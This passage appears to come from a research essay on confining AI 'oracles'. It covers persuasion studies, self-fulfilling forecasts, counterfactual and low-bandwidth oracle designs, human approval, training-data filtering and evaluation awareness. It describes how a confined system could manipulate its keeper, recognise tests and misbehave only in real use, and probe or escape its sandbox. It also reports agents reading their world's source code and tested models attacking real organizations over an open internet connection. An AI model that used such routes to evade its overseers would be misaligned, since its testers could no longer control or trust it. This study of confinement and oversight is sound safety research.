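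In a follow-up ten months later, *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave the programming tasks to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, running as an agent. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the initial instruction and approved commands. On four tasks that both human teams had completed, the model took 9 minutes 35 seconds on average, compared with 181 minutes for the team that had used Claude and 361 for the team that had not. It still could not control the ball well enough to bring it back. But on the tasks it could do, the person between the model and the robot added little except delay, which gives a company an obvious reason to let a model act directly instead of advising a person.

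Laboratory work has been harder to speed up. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public controlled trial of AI advice to novices in this kind of biology. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience goals but no instructions, and had them work alone in an equipped laboratory over eight weeks. The tasks together modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence, a skill that could be misused. All the participants could search the web, and a random half could also use the leading models of mid-2025, with their safety classifiers switched off.

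Four of the 77 people with AI finished the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance easily explains. On the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore consistent with no benefit or a substantial one, but a very large benefit is unlikely.

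Written tests had suggested that the models would help more. According to METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. One explanation is that text cannot teach manual skill, and both groups in the trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reanalysed the participants' conversations in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that the mid-2025 models also made frequent errors where a 2026 model gave correct advice. The reanalysis compares only advice, so it cannot show how many novices would finish the work with a newer model.

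The models in this trial had no control over laboratory equipment, so a rule against such access would have changed nothing. The quality of their advice and the skill of the people following it limited the models' effect. Developers can expect the advice to improve, and they have little control over who reads it.

### Persuasion

Advice helps people do what they already want to do, while persuasion changes what they want or believe. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. An oracle could try to persuade or manipulate the people it advises.

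AI models now persuade people by text better than human experts do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model or a person who argued for it, and rated it again. Conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a chat unrelated to politics, and the models moved them by 4.6 points more.

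The last experiment measured behaviour. After a conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years.

Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on a new decision about donating was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. This fading matters less when a single decision is enough, as when an oracle needs its keeper only to connect one cable.

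The models' advantage seems to come from how much they write. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a model to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. It also lost its lead over the debaters, whom the researchers had by then coached with the AI that beat them. Capping the length and speed of answers therefore weakens persuasion, but a capped model still persuades as well as a coached champion debater.

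Readers did not make up for this with careful judgment, since the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether people thought they had been lied to. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that models could substantially raise people's belief in a conspiracy theory as well as lower it. Instructing the model to give only accurate information greatly reduced its success at promoting the theories. This is a simple safeguard for a model that follows instructions, but developers could not rely on a misaligned model to obey it.

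People may even be less guarded with a machine than with another person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a person, but a model wrote all the replies. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people in pilot studies thought an AI's position was fixed, which made arguing with it seem pointless.

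Researchers arranged all these conversations. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when a chatbot has to wait for an opportunity to persuade. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned some participants to a version with secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The others kept the ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks, and some of them then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

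Eight weeks of covert argument by a chatbot moved support for a monthly basic income of $1,500 by about 1 percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, while one open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader three-question scale, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations, respectively. The covert effect was small partly because the chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations and never mentioned it to 40% of the people it was meant to persuade. Even among those it reached, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. Users of the covert version also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

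The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while the covert arguments might have been weeks old. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the final survey, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations, still less than a third of the open one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the persuasive power found in studies has not carried over to the wider world, and this experiment helps explain why.

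These results are reassuring about elections but much less so about an oracle and its keeper. A keeper's job is to talk to the system at length about the matters it was built to advise on, so the system would have many chances to persuade. This is closer to the open conversation than to eight weeks of ordinary chat. Suspicion alone may not protect the keeper. Participants in the open conversation were far more likely than others to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, but it still moved their views by 21 points. None of these experiments tested whether an AI system could get a trained guard to break a rule, which is much harder than changing someone's view of a welfare policy.

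### A forecast with two right answers

A prediction can change the world without giving advice or making an argument. Suppose 1,000 people keep their savings in a small bank, and an oracle forecasts how many will withdraw them this week. Fifty would do so anyway. If the bank publishes a forecast below 300, nobody else reacts and 50 people withdraw. If it publishes a forecast of 300 or more, people take fright and 900 withdraw. Writing f for the forecast and w(f) for the number who then withdraw,

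w(f) = 50 if f < 300, and w(f) = 900 if f ≥ 300.

A forecast is self-consistent if publishing it makes it come true, that is, if w(f) = f. Two values satisfy this condition, 50 and 900.

| Forecast | Withdrawals if people read it | Squared error if they read it | Squared error if nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 50 | 22,500 | 22,500 |
| 400 | 900 | 250,000 | 122,500 |
| 900 | 900 | 0 | 722,500 |

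An oracle rewarded for accurate published forecasts gets a perfect score whether it forecasts 50 or 900. Its forecast could ruin the bank, and an auditor who later compared the forecast with events would find no mistake. This could happen even if the oracle has no goal of making the bank fail. If both forecasts earn the same reward, an accident of training may determine which one it gives.

Some forecasts influence events but have only one self-consistent value. Armstrong and O'Rourke invented companies whose profit, once investors and customers have seen the forecast, equals 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would have made 6, a forecast of 6 produces a profit of

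0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8.

The forecast is therefore too low. An oracle trained to match published results would keep raising the forecast until it reached 10.5, where 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. That figure is accurate, but 4.5 of it comes from the forecast's own effect.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed two oracle designs to deal with manipulative answers. Their worst-case assumptions were that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that its overriding goal is to be released, and that at least one possible answer would lead people to release it. Under these assumptions, an ordinary oracle always gives an answer that frees it.

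Their counterfactual oracle earns a reward only when its answer goes unread. After the oracle has answered, a random process with a small probability, say 1%, hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it. In the other 99% of cases the oracle receives nothing and shuts down, and only afterwards do people read what it wrote. In symbols,

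reward = 1(unread) × score(answer, outcome),

where 1(unread) equals 1 if nobody reads the answer and 0 if somebody does. An answer that tricks a reader gains the oracle nothing, because whenever there is a reader the reward is zero. The best strategy is to predict what will happen if nobody sees the prediction.

Applied to the bank, with the score equal to minus the squared error, a forecast of 50 has an expected reward of 0. A forecast of 900 has an expected reward of

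0.01 × −(900 − 50)² = −7,225.

The oracle therefore chooses 50, and its readers stay calm. This score also works when the outcome is uncertain. If either 40 or 60 people would withdraw, with equal probability, a forecast of 50 has an average squared error of 100, while a forecast of 40 or 60 has an average of 200. Statisticians call a score like this, where reporting the true expected value gives the best result, a proper scoring rule for an average.

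For the invented companies, the counterfactual oracle forecasts a profit of 6, even though the actual profit is 7.8 once the forecast is published. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network as a counterfactual oracle on 26 such companies. Its error fell to zero when nobody saw the forecast, but not when people did. Someone who needs the actual profit would have to correct for the forecast's influence separately.

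The design assumes that nothing the oracle writes can corrupt the automatic scorer, and that the oracle tries to maximize only its reward for the current question. It also requires that people not read the hidden answers or put the same question to a second oracle, since the first could then base its answer on what people would do after reading the second's. The most doubtful assumption is that the oracle pursues the reward its designers wrote down. Training can produce a system with other goals, which might still manipulate people even after the reward for manipulation is removed.

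The oracle also learns slowly because it gets feedback only on hidden answers. If each answer has a 1% chance of being hidden, collecting 500 scored answers takes about 50,000 questions.

Some questions don't suit the design. A forecast of whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tests the treatment even when the forecast stays hidden. Similarly, a hidden blueprint can be tested only if an automatic system builds the machine and tests it. Flood warnings raise a moral difficulty. Officials want to know how many people would drown without a warning, but the forecast is scored only when they never receive it.

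### Choosing from a short list

In the second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, people can read every answer, but the oracle can only choose from a fixed list of N answers, so each carries at most log₂ N bits. It can't send a message that would free it unless that message is on the list. This protection holds whatever the oracle's goals are, which is a considerable advantage over the counterfactual design.

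Suppose the list contains eight companies and the question is which one's shares will do best next week. The answer carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a reward based on the chosen company's rank r at the end of the week:

reward = (N − r) / (N − 1).

The oracle's reward is 1 (7/7) if the company it names comes first, about 0.71 (5/7) if it comes third, and 0 if it comes last. People can also use the design for questions with no obvious right answer, such as which research project to fund. They fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better they think its choice turned out.

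The design relies on every answer on the list being safe and on the oracle not planning across several questions, since a series of harmless answers might add up to a dangerous message. The same problem arises if several oracles each answer part of a question. For example, a user who trusts only five-bit answers might choose among 1,024 possibilities by asking two oracles for half of the answer each. Each half comes from a list of 32, so the user could check all 64 halves and still miss a dangerous pair among the 32 × 32 = 1,024 combinations. The oracles might cooperate if the user can judge only the complete answer, but they have no reason to if the user can score the first half before asking for the second.

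A low-bandwidth oracle cannot explain its reasoning, write a program or propose anything its users haven't already thought of. It therefore can't supply the inventions that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind. Limiting the oracle to a short list of answers also doesn't prevent self-fulfilling forecasts. Even if the bank's oracle could only choose between "about 50" and "about 900", a single bit, either answer would come true. The question about shares has the same weakness if investors buy whichever company the oracle names. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against questions whose answers can make an unlikely outcome likely.

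For forecasts like the bank's, the two designs work better together. Scoring only unread answers removes the reward for choosing 900, and the short list limits the damage if the oracle ignores its reward. Ordinary chatbots have neither protection, because they write at length on almost any subject and the people who rate their answers during training have read them.

### How much human approval adds

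Most companies rely on a simpler safeguard, in which a person approves what the AI system proposes. Users approve 93% of Claude Code's requests, but most requests are presumably harmless, so we can't tell from this rate whether users are careful.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them harmful, and the user refuses 70. A user who refused at random would stop fewer than one of the ten on average. A perfect reviewer could stop all ten and refuse 60 harmless requests for other reasons, such as a change of plan. Both would approve 93% of the requests. A company could tell them apart by mixing a few simulated harmful requests in with the real ones and counting how many the user refuses.

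Even a good reviewer offers limited protection against a system that can keep trying. If a reviewer stops 90% of harmful requests and judges each one independently, the chance that at least one of 20 gets through is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

Refusals should therefore have consequences. After one or two serious requests are refused, the software could end the task and alert someone else.

Approval also depends on the reviewer understanding the proposal. In *Project Fetch*, the team with Claude produced about nine times as much code as the other team, and participants on both teams guessed that the team without Claude would do better in a quiz about the robot's software. Reviewers can also miss simple errors, including their own. The team with Claude told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds when the other team's table was less than five metres away, and an organizer had to grab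 the robot. Anthropic attributes the mistake to the team's own arithmetic.

A person is a good check on proposals whose effects are easy to see and reverse. Anyone can notice that an agent has put the wrong size shirt in a shopping basket. Someone who approves thousands of lines of code, or a new chemical compound, has to rely on tests. A test can show fairly quickly that a compound lowers blood pressure, but showing that the compound does nothing else takes much longer. If the same AI system also designed the test, the person's approval adds very little. Military pledges to keep humans in control face the same problem, since an officer with a minute to decide may have no information except the system's recommendation.

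### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues proposed in 2025 to build an oracle with no goals, which they called Scientist AI. Current chatbots are trained partly to imitate people and partly to give answers that people like, and Bengio's group regards both kinds of training as sources of unwanted goals. Scientist AI would instead explain what it observes. One part, the world model, would generate theories to explain the data, and the other would use those theories to estimate how probable an answer to a question is.

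The system would keep several theories in play and weight them by how well the evidence supports them. Suppose it gives one theory of a disease a weight of 0.7 and a rival theory 0.3. The first implies a 10% chance that a certain drug is harmful, and the second implies 90%. The system would report

0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.34.

A system that adopted only the likelier theory would report 10%, and a doctor might wrongly consider the drug fairly safe. Bengio's group also wants to use Scientist AI as a guardrail for other systems. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action causes serious harm, and ordinary software would block the action if the estimate exceeded a limit. The guardrail would replace a human approver, who can tire, but its estimates would be only as accurate as its theories.

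One objection is that a system without goals is easy to turn into an agent. A programmer could run it in a loop, as is done with language models, and ask it at each step which action is most likely to achieve some aim. The restriction would then depend on whoever controls the surrounding software, as it does today.

Critics also doubt that Scientist AI would stay competitive. Agents can run experiments and choose what to learn next, whereas Scientist AI would need someone to run the experiments it identified as informative. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a company that tightly confined its AI would lose to a more reckless one. Their argument applies to every restriction that makes a system less useful, and it is a reason to impose such restrictions on all companies at once. It does not bear on whether Scientist AI would be safe.

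A harder problem is whether training can produce a very capable predictor that has no goals. If planning helps a system find good theories, training may reward planning, and developers would have to verify that the system's plans concern only its theories. The proposal is a research programme, and it is not yet clear how well its methods would work on models as large as today's largest.

Even a perfect Scientist AI would leave all three routes open. Unless it refused to answer, people could use its correct advice to do harm, such as making a weapon. Its answers could persuade people, since they give weight to a source that is usually right. If someone asked it how many of the bank's customers would withdraw their savings, a forecast of either 50 or 900 would still be accurate if published. A user could avoid this by asking what would happen if nobody read the answer, but would have to know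 in advance that the answer might affect the outcome.

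## What a system can learn without a connection

An oracle can forecast withdrawals from a bank only if it knows something about banks and their customers. It got that knowledge through information channels, which are any routes, intended or not, by which facts about the outside world reach an AI system. Several of these channels stay open after the system is disconnected from the network.

The facts a system takes in matter because it can use them in its answers even without tools. A model that has learned a dangerous subject can explain it to any user. Facts about people could help it influence them, as Chalmers warned. A model that knows enough to recognize a test may also behave well only while the test lasts, which would mislead the developers who rely on the result.

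### Filtering the training data

A language model gets most of its information from its training text, before anyone decides whether to give it tools. If that text includes a large part of the public web, the model can draw on the web's contents offline, up to the date its developer collected them. The developer can keep a subject from the model by deleting text about it before training.

Developers already filter some material out of training text. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the model's developers removed sexual content and sensitive personal data, and that they plan filters aimed at particular harms.

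In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well filtering training data keeps models from learning about biological weapons. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words). A program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist. The strictest filter deleted all the flagged documents, which made up 8.4% of the main training text. A milder version used a small classifier in the last phase of training to keep flagged documents that were harmless. Filtering with the classifier took less than 1% as much computing power as training.

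The filtered models performed at about chance on questions about the removed subject when the researchers scored each possible answer separately, so that the models could not compare the options. Filtering did not measurably reduce their general knowledge. It also held up better than attempts to suppress the subject after a model had learned it, even when the researchers trained the models further on 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed.

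The filtered models did well, however, when the missing information was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on summaries of biology papers and included the relevant summary with each question. Filtering had removed facts from the models but not their ability to read and apply a text. Adding a second safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of the subject, prevented the models from using the summaries this way, but no combination the researchers tried withstood an attacker who could also retrain the model.

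A filter is therefore most useful for a system that cannot read the live web, because the web would supply much of what the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right passage for a model may not need the model. They also see an advantage for companies that keep their weights private, because those companies could store sensitive knowledge in a separate database and open it only to trusted users.

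Deleting whole documents is a crude method, because a harmless document may contain one dangerous paragraph. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they deleted whole documents, the equivalent figure was about 1/30. For the same loss of medical knowledge, removing tokens also did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject. Both methods worked better as the models grew, but even the largest model was tiny by current standards.

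A model can still learn from small amounts of material that filtering leaves behind. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on English documents, learned some basic French from phrases scattered through them. Finding every such fragment requires accurately labeling an enormous amount of text, which *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) identifies as the critical difficulty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns of high costs, filtering errors and damage to the quality of the remaining data.

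Even filtering by date is hard. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model they trained only on text from before 1931. According to AI Beat (2026), the model still contains some information about Franklin Roosevelt and the Second World War.

### Piecing together a missing fact

A filter that deletes every statement of a fact may leave hints that let a model infer the fact. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. They gave five large cities meaningless names, such as "City 50337" for Paris. They then trained GPT-3.5 further on about 5,000 statements per city, each giving the city's distance or direction from a known place at least 2,000 kilometres away. None of the statements identified the city.

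Afterwards the researchers asked which country City 50337 was in and what people commonly ate there. The model named France and answered such questions well above the baseline, without seeing any distances in the prompt or writing out its reasoning. In other tasks, models estimated a coin's bias after training on individual flips, or wrote out a mathematical function after training only on pairs of inputs and outputs. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the tasks the researchers gave to both. GPT-3.5 failed to learn some of the functions, and Treutlein and colleagues describe this kind of learning as unreliable.

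The city task was also easier than recovering a deleted fact would usually be. The model already knew a lot about Paris and only had to link a new name to it, with thousands of clues about that link. A model that had never read about a laboratory method would have to reconstruct the method itself. The models in *Deep Ignorance* apparently could not do this, since they scored at chance on some tests even though more than 90% of their training documents remained. Larger models might reconstruct more.

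Later work found that models draw similar conclusions about themselves. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) mentions models that described themselves as risk-takers after training on examples of risky choices. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) recounts an experiment in which training a model to give nineteenth-century names for birds made it act as if it lived in that century. Models also absorb more from sources that the rest of their training data confirms, according to research summarized in *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025). To judge a filter, a developer therefore has to question the trained model, because searching the remaining text for the deleted fact is not enough.

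### Prompts and the recognition of tests

A system learns something from every prompt. If the owner of the online shop pastes an error message into the chatbot, the message may include the date, a server name and a customer's address. Attached files can reveal more, since many photographs record when and where they were taken, and documents often store their author's name. Most of these details are harmless, and some help the model answer.

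A model can also use the wording and content of a conversation to detect whether it is in a test. In 2025 Needham and colleagues built the first large benchmark for this ability, with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. They asked nine leading models whether each transcript came from a test or from real use. The best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen test a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing yields 0.5 and perfect separation yields 1.

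Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) updated the measurement in *EvalDetectBench*, using 746 transcripts and 12 models. They chose up to five questions separately for each model, because questions that worked well for one could work badly for another. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Each company's newest model did best, with scores rising from 0.76 to 0.89 at Anthropic, from 0.78 to 0.83 at OpenAI and from 0.76 to 0.87 at Google. These scores are not directly comparable with Needham's because the transcripts and questions differed.

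These scores partly measure writing style. Every model that Li and colleagues compared judged transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 to be the most like real use, and which model wrote a transcript explained about 11% of the variation in judgments. The public conversations they used may also differ from a company's actual traffic. Because they asked each model directly, they treat the results as an upper limit on what it would notice without being asked, provided it answers honestly.

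Researchers can examine a model's internal activity instead of asking it whether it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) did this with six models and found that all of them internally distinguished test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7. A study of 37 open models, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), argues that recognizing tests involves several abilities, so a single score can mislead.

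A model that recognizes tests imperfectly could still badly distort a safety test. Suppose it recognizes 80% of tests and mistakes 20% of real conversations for tests, which is compatible with an AUROC of 0.89. If it misbehaves whenever it thinks a conversation is real, it will misbehave in 20% of tests and 80% of real conversations. The rate measured in testing would be a quarter of the real one, although evaluators who ran enough tests would still catch the misbehavior. No one has shown that current models consistently behave this way.

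Evaluators can remove some of the clues that a model is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes clues in the environment from clues in the task. AISI's researchers made the environment more realistic by improving the software around their tests. But they think the task itself may unavoidably reveal the test, because many of the risks they study arise only in high-stakes work that people probably don't yet give to models.

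### Traces in the computing environment

An agent with a command line can also inspect the machine it runs on. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, gave coding agents control of a body on a simulated island for thirty hours without a task. Early runs had no sandbox, and some agents read the source code of their world or found other runs in progress and began to interact with them. Agents also inferred from the surrounding folders that they were subjects of an experiment, and started writing notes about what it might be testing. The researchers don't report how often this happened.

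They solved the problem with a sandbox that gave each agent its own view of the files and no network connection except to the island. The agents could still tell the time. One arranged twelve blocks as a clock face and, at 16:00 real-world time, decided to stand where the hour hand would be.

The agents could also learn about the sandboxed world by experimenting. Six of the 13 agents in the main experiment discovered that a block flies much higher if they throw it mid-jump. The researchers had not known this, because an AI system that wrote the simulator's code had added the rule without being asked. The discovery was harmless, but an agent could find a security flaw in the same way. A chatbot without tools cannot list folders or throw blocks, so taking tools away greatly limits what a system can learn by experimenting.

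### Feedback during training

Developers often train a model by scoring its attempts at a task. The model can learn from these scores how the scoring works, such as which mistakes a checking program misses or what human raters like to read. A million pass-or-fail scores carry at most a million bits, or 125 kilobytes. That is very little compared with the training text, but all of it concerns what the scorer rewards.

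Li and colleagues cite two signs that training can make models more alert to tests. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later. Other researchers found that, during training aimed only at improving its abilities, OpenAI's o3 began to reason about how it would be assessed. The first result may partly reflect the model becoming more likely to mention its suspicion, since a model can recognize a test without saying so.

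Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle also receives outside information through training, since it learns something about events each time one of its forecasts is scored. A developer can prevent this by ending the training, but then the oracle stops improving.

### The evolved radio

Feedback can also lead a system to use a physical signal that nobody meant to supply. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular electrical wave, with a target frequency of 25,000 cycles a second. A computer connected ten transistors through programmable switches, measured the output of each physical circuit, and generated new designs from those that scored best.

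Ten of the 20 runs produced a working oscillator, but some circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, with metal tracks on the circuit board serving as an aerial. Random arrangements of transistors almost never oscillate, so the experimenters had rewarded any strong output, even noise, to get the process started. The radio signals stayed steady throughout each two-millisecond measurement, which was long enough to earn a good score.

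Other circuits depended on other incidental conditions in the laboratory. Some worked only while an oscilloscope was attached, and some stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In many of the circuits that did not oscillate, the output voltage rose when someone's hand came close.

The experiment is a good warning that optimization can exploit any signal that raises the score, even one the designers did not think of. It is much weaker evidence about language models. Bird and Layzell deliberately let the transistors respond to small voltages, whereas ordinary computer chips force each signal to a 0 or a 1, which discards most small disturbances. Software gets information about its physical surroundings mainly from things it can read, such as clocks, temperature sensors and the time other programs take to run. A model without tools gets these readings only if somebody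 puts them in its prompt.

Two machines without a network connection can also exchange data through heat, sound, light or radio waves if each runs a program written for the purpose. Security researchers have demonstrated this, usually over short distances. Heat carries a few bits an hour, sound perhaps tens of bits a second, and light can carry thousands. A page or two of text, about 12,000 bits, would take months by heat, minutes by sound or seconds by light. Such channels can leak a secret key, but most are far too slow to transfer a large model's weights.

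### How much a few pictures could reveal

People who discuss AI confinement have long disagreed about how much a very intelligent system could infer from very little information. In Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* (May 2008), unusually clever humans notice stars flickering in a pattern that carries one bit a second. In about seven weeks they receive 4,194,304 bits, roughly half a megabyte. From this message and later ones they work out the physics of the senders' universe, and they eventually outwit the senders, who never suspected how much they had revealed. The humans in the story represent an AI, and the senders represent the people who built it.

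Yudkowsky also claimed that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would, by the third frame, be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

In 2023 a computational physicist who writes as titotal argued that this was wrong or at least misleading. The first few frames would reveal a lot, such as that objects exist in three dimensions and that the apple accelerates, but later frames would mostly repeat the same information. Many explanations also fit an apple's fall. The ground might push or pull on everything equally, or the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship. The explanation that masses attract each other requires an enormous planet that the camera cannot see.

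Watching two apples would not help. If each weighs 0.1 kilograms and they are half a metre apart, the force between them is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. In ten seconds this would move each apple by about

½ × (2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s²) × (10 s)² ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ metres,

or roughly the width of a dozen hydrogen atoms. (titotal's own figure is about ten times smaller because of a slip in the arithmetic, which doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. The pictures in titotal's article also came from computer graphics, so whatever produced the images, it was not general relativity.

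Defenders of Yudkowsky's claim reply that the basic equations of physics would fit in less than a kilobyte, while a few pictures contain megabytes. Sceptics answer that equations alone don't predict any pixels, and that the system would also have to work out that it was looking through a camera, on a planet, at a fruit. The two sides are partly discussing different things. A superintelligence might well include general relativity in a list of possible theories, as Yudkowsky says, but three frames would give it little reason to prefer that theory to simpler ones. To make use of the list, it would need to know which theory was true.

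### Bits, ambiguity and computation

The number of bits a system receives is only one limit on what it can infer. Suppose the system has to work out which of 1,024 equally likely laboratories is running it. Identifying the laboratory takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, and a one-megabyte photograph contains 8 million, so the number of bits is no obstacle.

But suppose the photograph shows only a plain door of a kind that 64 of the laboratories have. It narrows the possibilities from 1,024 to 64, which provides

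log₂ (1,024 / 64) = 4 bits

of useful information. The other six are missing, and a thousand more photographs of the same door would not supply them.

Suppose the system also has a file, encrypted with a 128-bit key, that names the laboratory, and only one key produces readable text. The file contains enough information to identify the laboratory, but the system still has to find the key. Testing all 2¹²⁸ keys at a billion billion a second would take about 11 trillion years.

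A more intelligent system might overcome the last limit by finding a flaw in the encryption, and might notice details in the photograph that a person would miss. But it could not tell apart two laboratories that would have produced exactly the same picture. For that it would need new evidence, usually from an experiment that varies one thing at a time. The agents on the island could run such an experiment by comparing throws with and without a jump. An oracle that only answers questions has to persuade somebody to run the experiment, or wait until its users happen to supply the result.

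Unlike the system in Yudkowsky's example, current models start out knowing an enormous amount. The folders around the island agents contained very little about the experiment, but the agents already knew how researchers organize their work. A few bits can be enough to identify something a model has read about many times. So the story's warning about careless senders seems to me more relevant to today's models than the claim about the apple.

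The Decoder mentions a test, suggested by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, that bears on part of this dispute. The test is whether a model trained only on text up to 1911 could derive general relativity by itself. The model would have far more evidence than three frames, including decades of astronomers' reports that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory, so success would show what a model can infer from plentiful evidence, not from very little. The developers would also have to keep later physics out of the training text, since a single misdated page might give away the answer.

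### What it costs to narrow each channel

| Channel | How to narrow it | Main cost | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Delete documents or passages on a subject | Labelling the text, and some loss of neighbouring subjects | Hints in the remaining text |
| Prompts and files | Remove names, dates and hidden file data | Less specific answers | The question itself |
| Computing environment | Remove tools, or give the agent its own file system | Lost abilities, or work on the sandbox | For an agent, the clock and the behaviour of the sandbox |
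| Training feedback | Score fewer attempts, or stop training | Slower improvement or none | What the model learned from earlier scores |
| Physical signals | Block access to sensors and clocks, and shield or separate the machines | Special equipment and rooms | Faint or slow signals |

A system has to receive some information to be usable at all, because it must be trained on text and given a question to answer. A user can disguise the question, for instance by asking for the shortest route between 20 numbered points instead of 20 named towns. The answer would be just as good, but a model that has learned the map might recognize the towns from the distances. For most questions, though, removing context makes the answer worse. For example, a doctor who leaves out a patient's age and other medicines to protect privacy may get advice that is wrong for that patient.

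## What the model is told, and whether the environment is really closed

Developers who test models often write "You do not have internet access" into the prompt, and the model usually has no better information about its environment when it starts. In 2026 several companies discovered that models given this message had been running on machines with internet access, and that some of the models had attacked real organizations.

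### Three meanings of "no internet access"

"No internet access" can be a fact about a machine, a claim someone makes to the model, or an instruction to the model. It is a fact if the machine cannot exchange data with the internet, either directly or through any other machine it can reach. "You do not have internet access" is a claim that saves the model from wasting time on downloads that would fail. But the claim can be false, and putting it in a prompt does not close any connection. "You should not access the internet" is an instruction, which the model can disobey.

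| State of the machine | What the prompt contains | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Claim | The claim is true, and the model stays inside whether or not it believes it |
| Closed | Instruction | The model stays inside, and any attempt to get out is a clear breach that a monitor can report |
| Open by mistake | Claim | The model has a reason to mistake real websites for part of the exercise |
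| Open by mistake | Instruction | Only the model's obedience keeps it off the internet |
| Open on purpose | No rule about using the connection | The model has to guess what its testers would allow |

AISI's test in July 2026 is an example of the last row. AISI's prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and some systems they could not, but included no explicit instructions on how they could use the open internet (OpenAI, 2026). AISI considers this a possible cause of the agents' behavior.

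### Four incidents at one testing company

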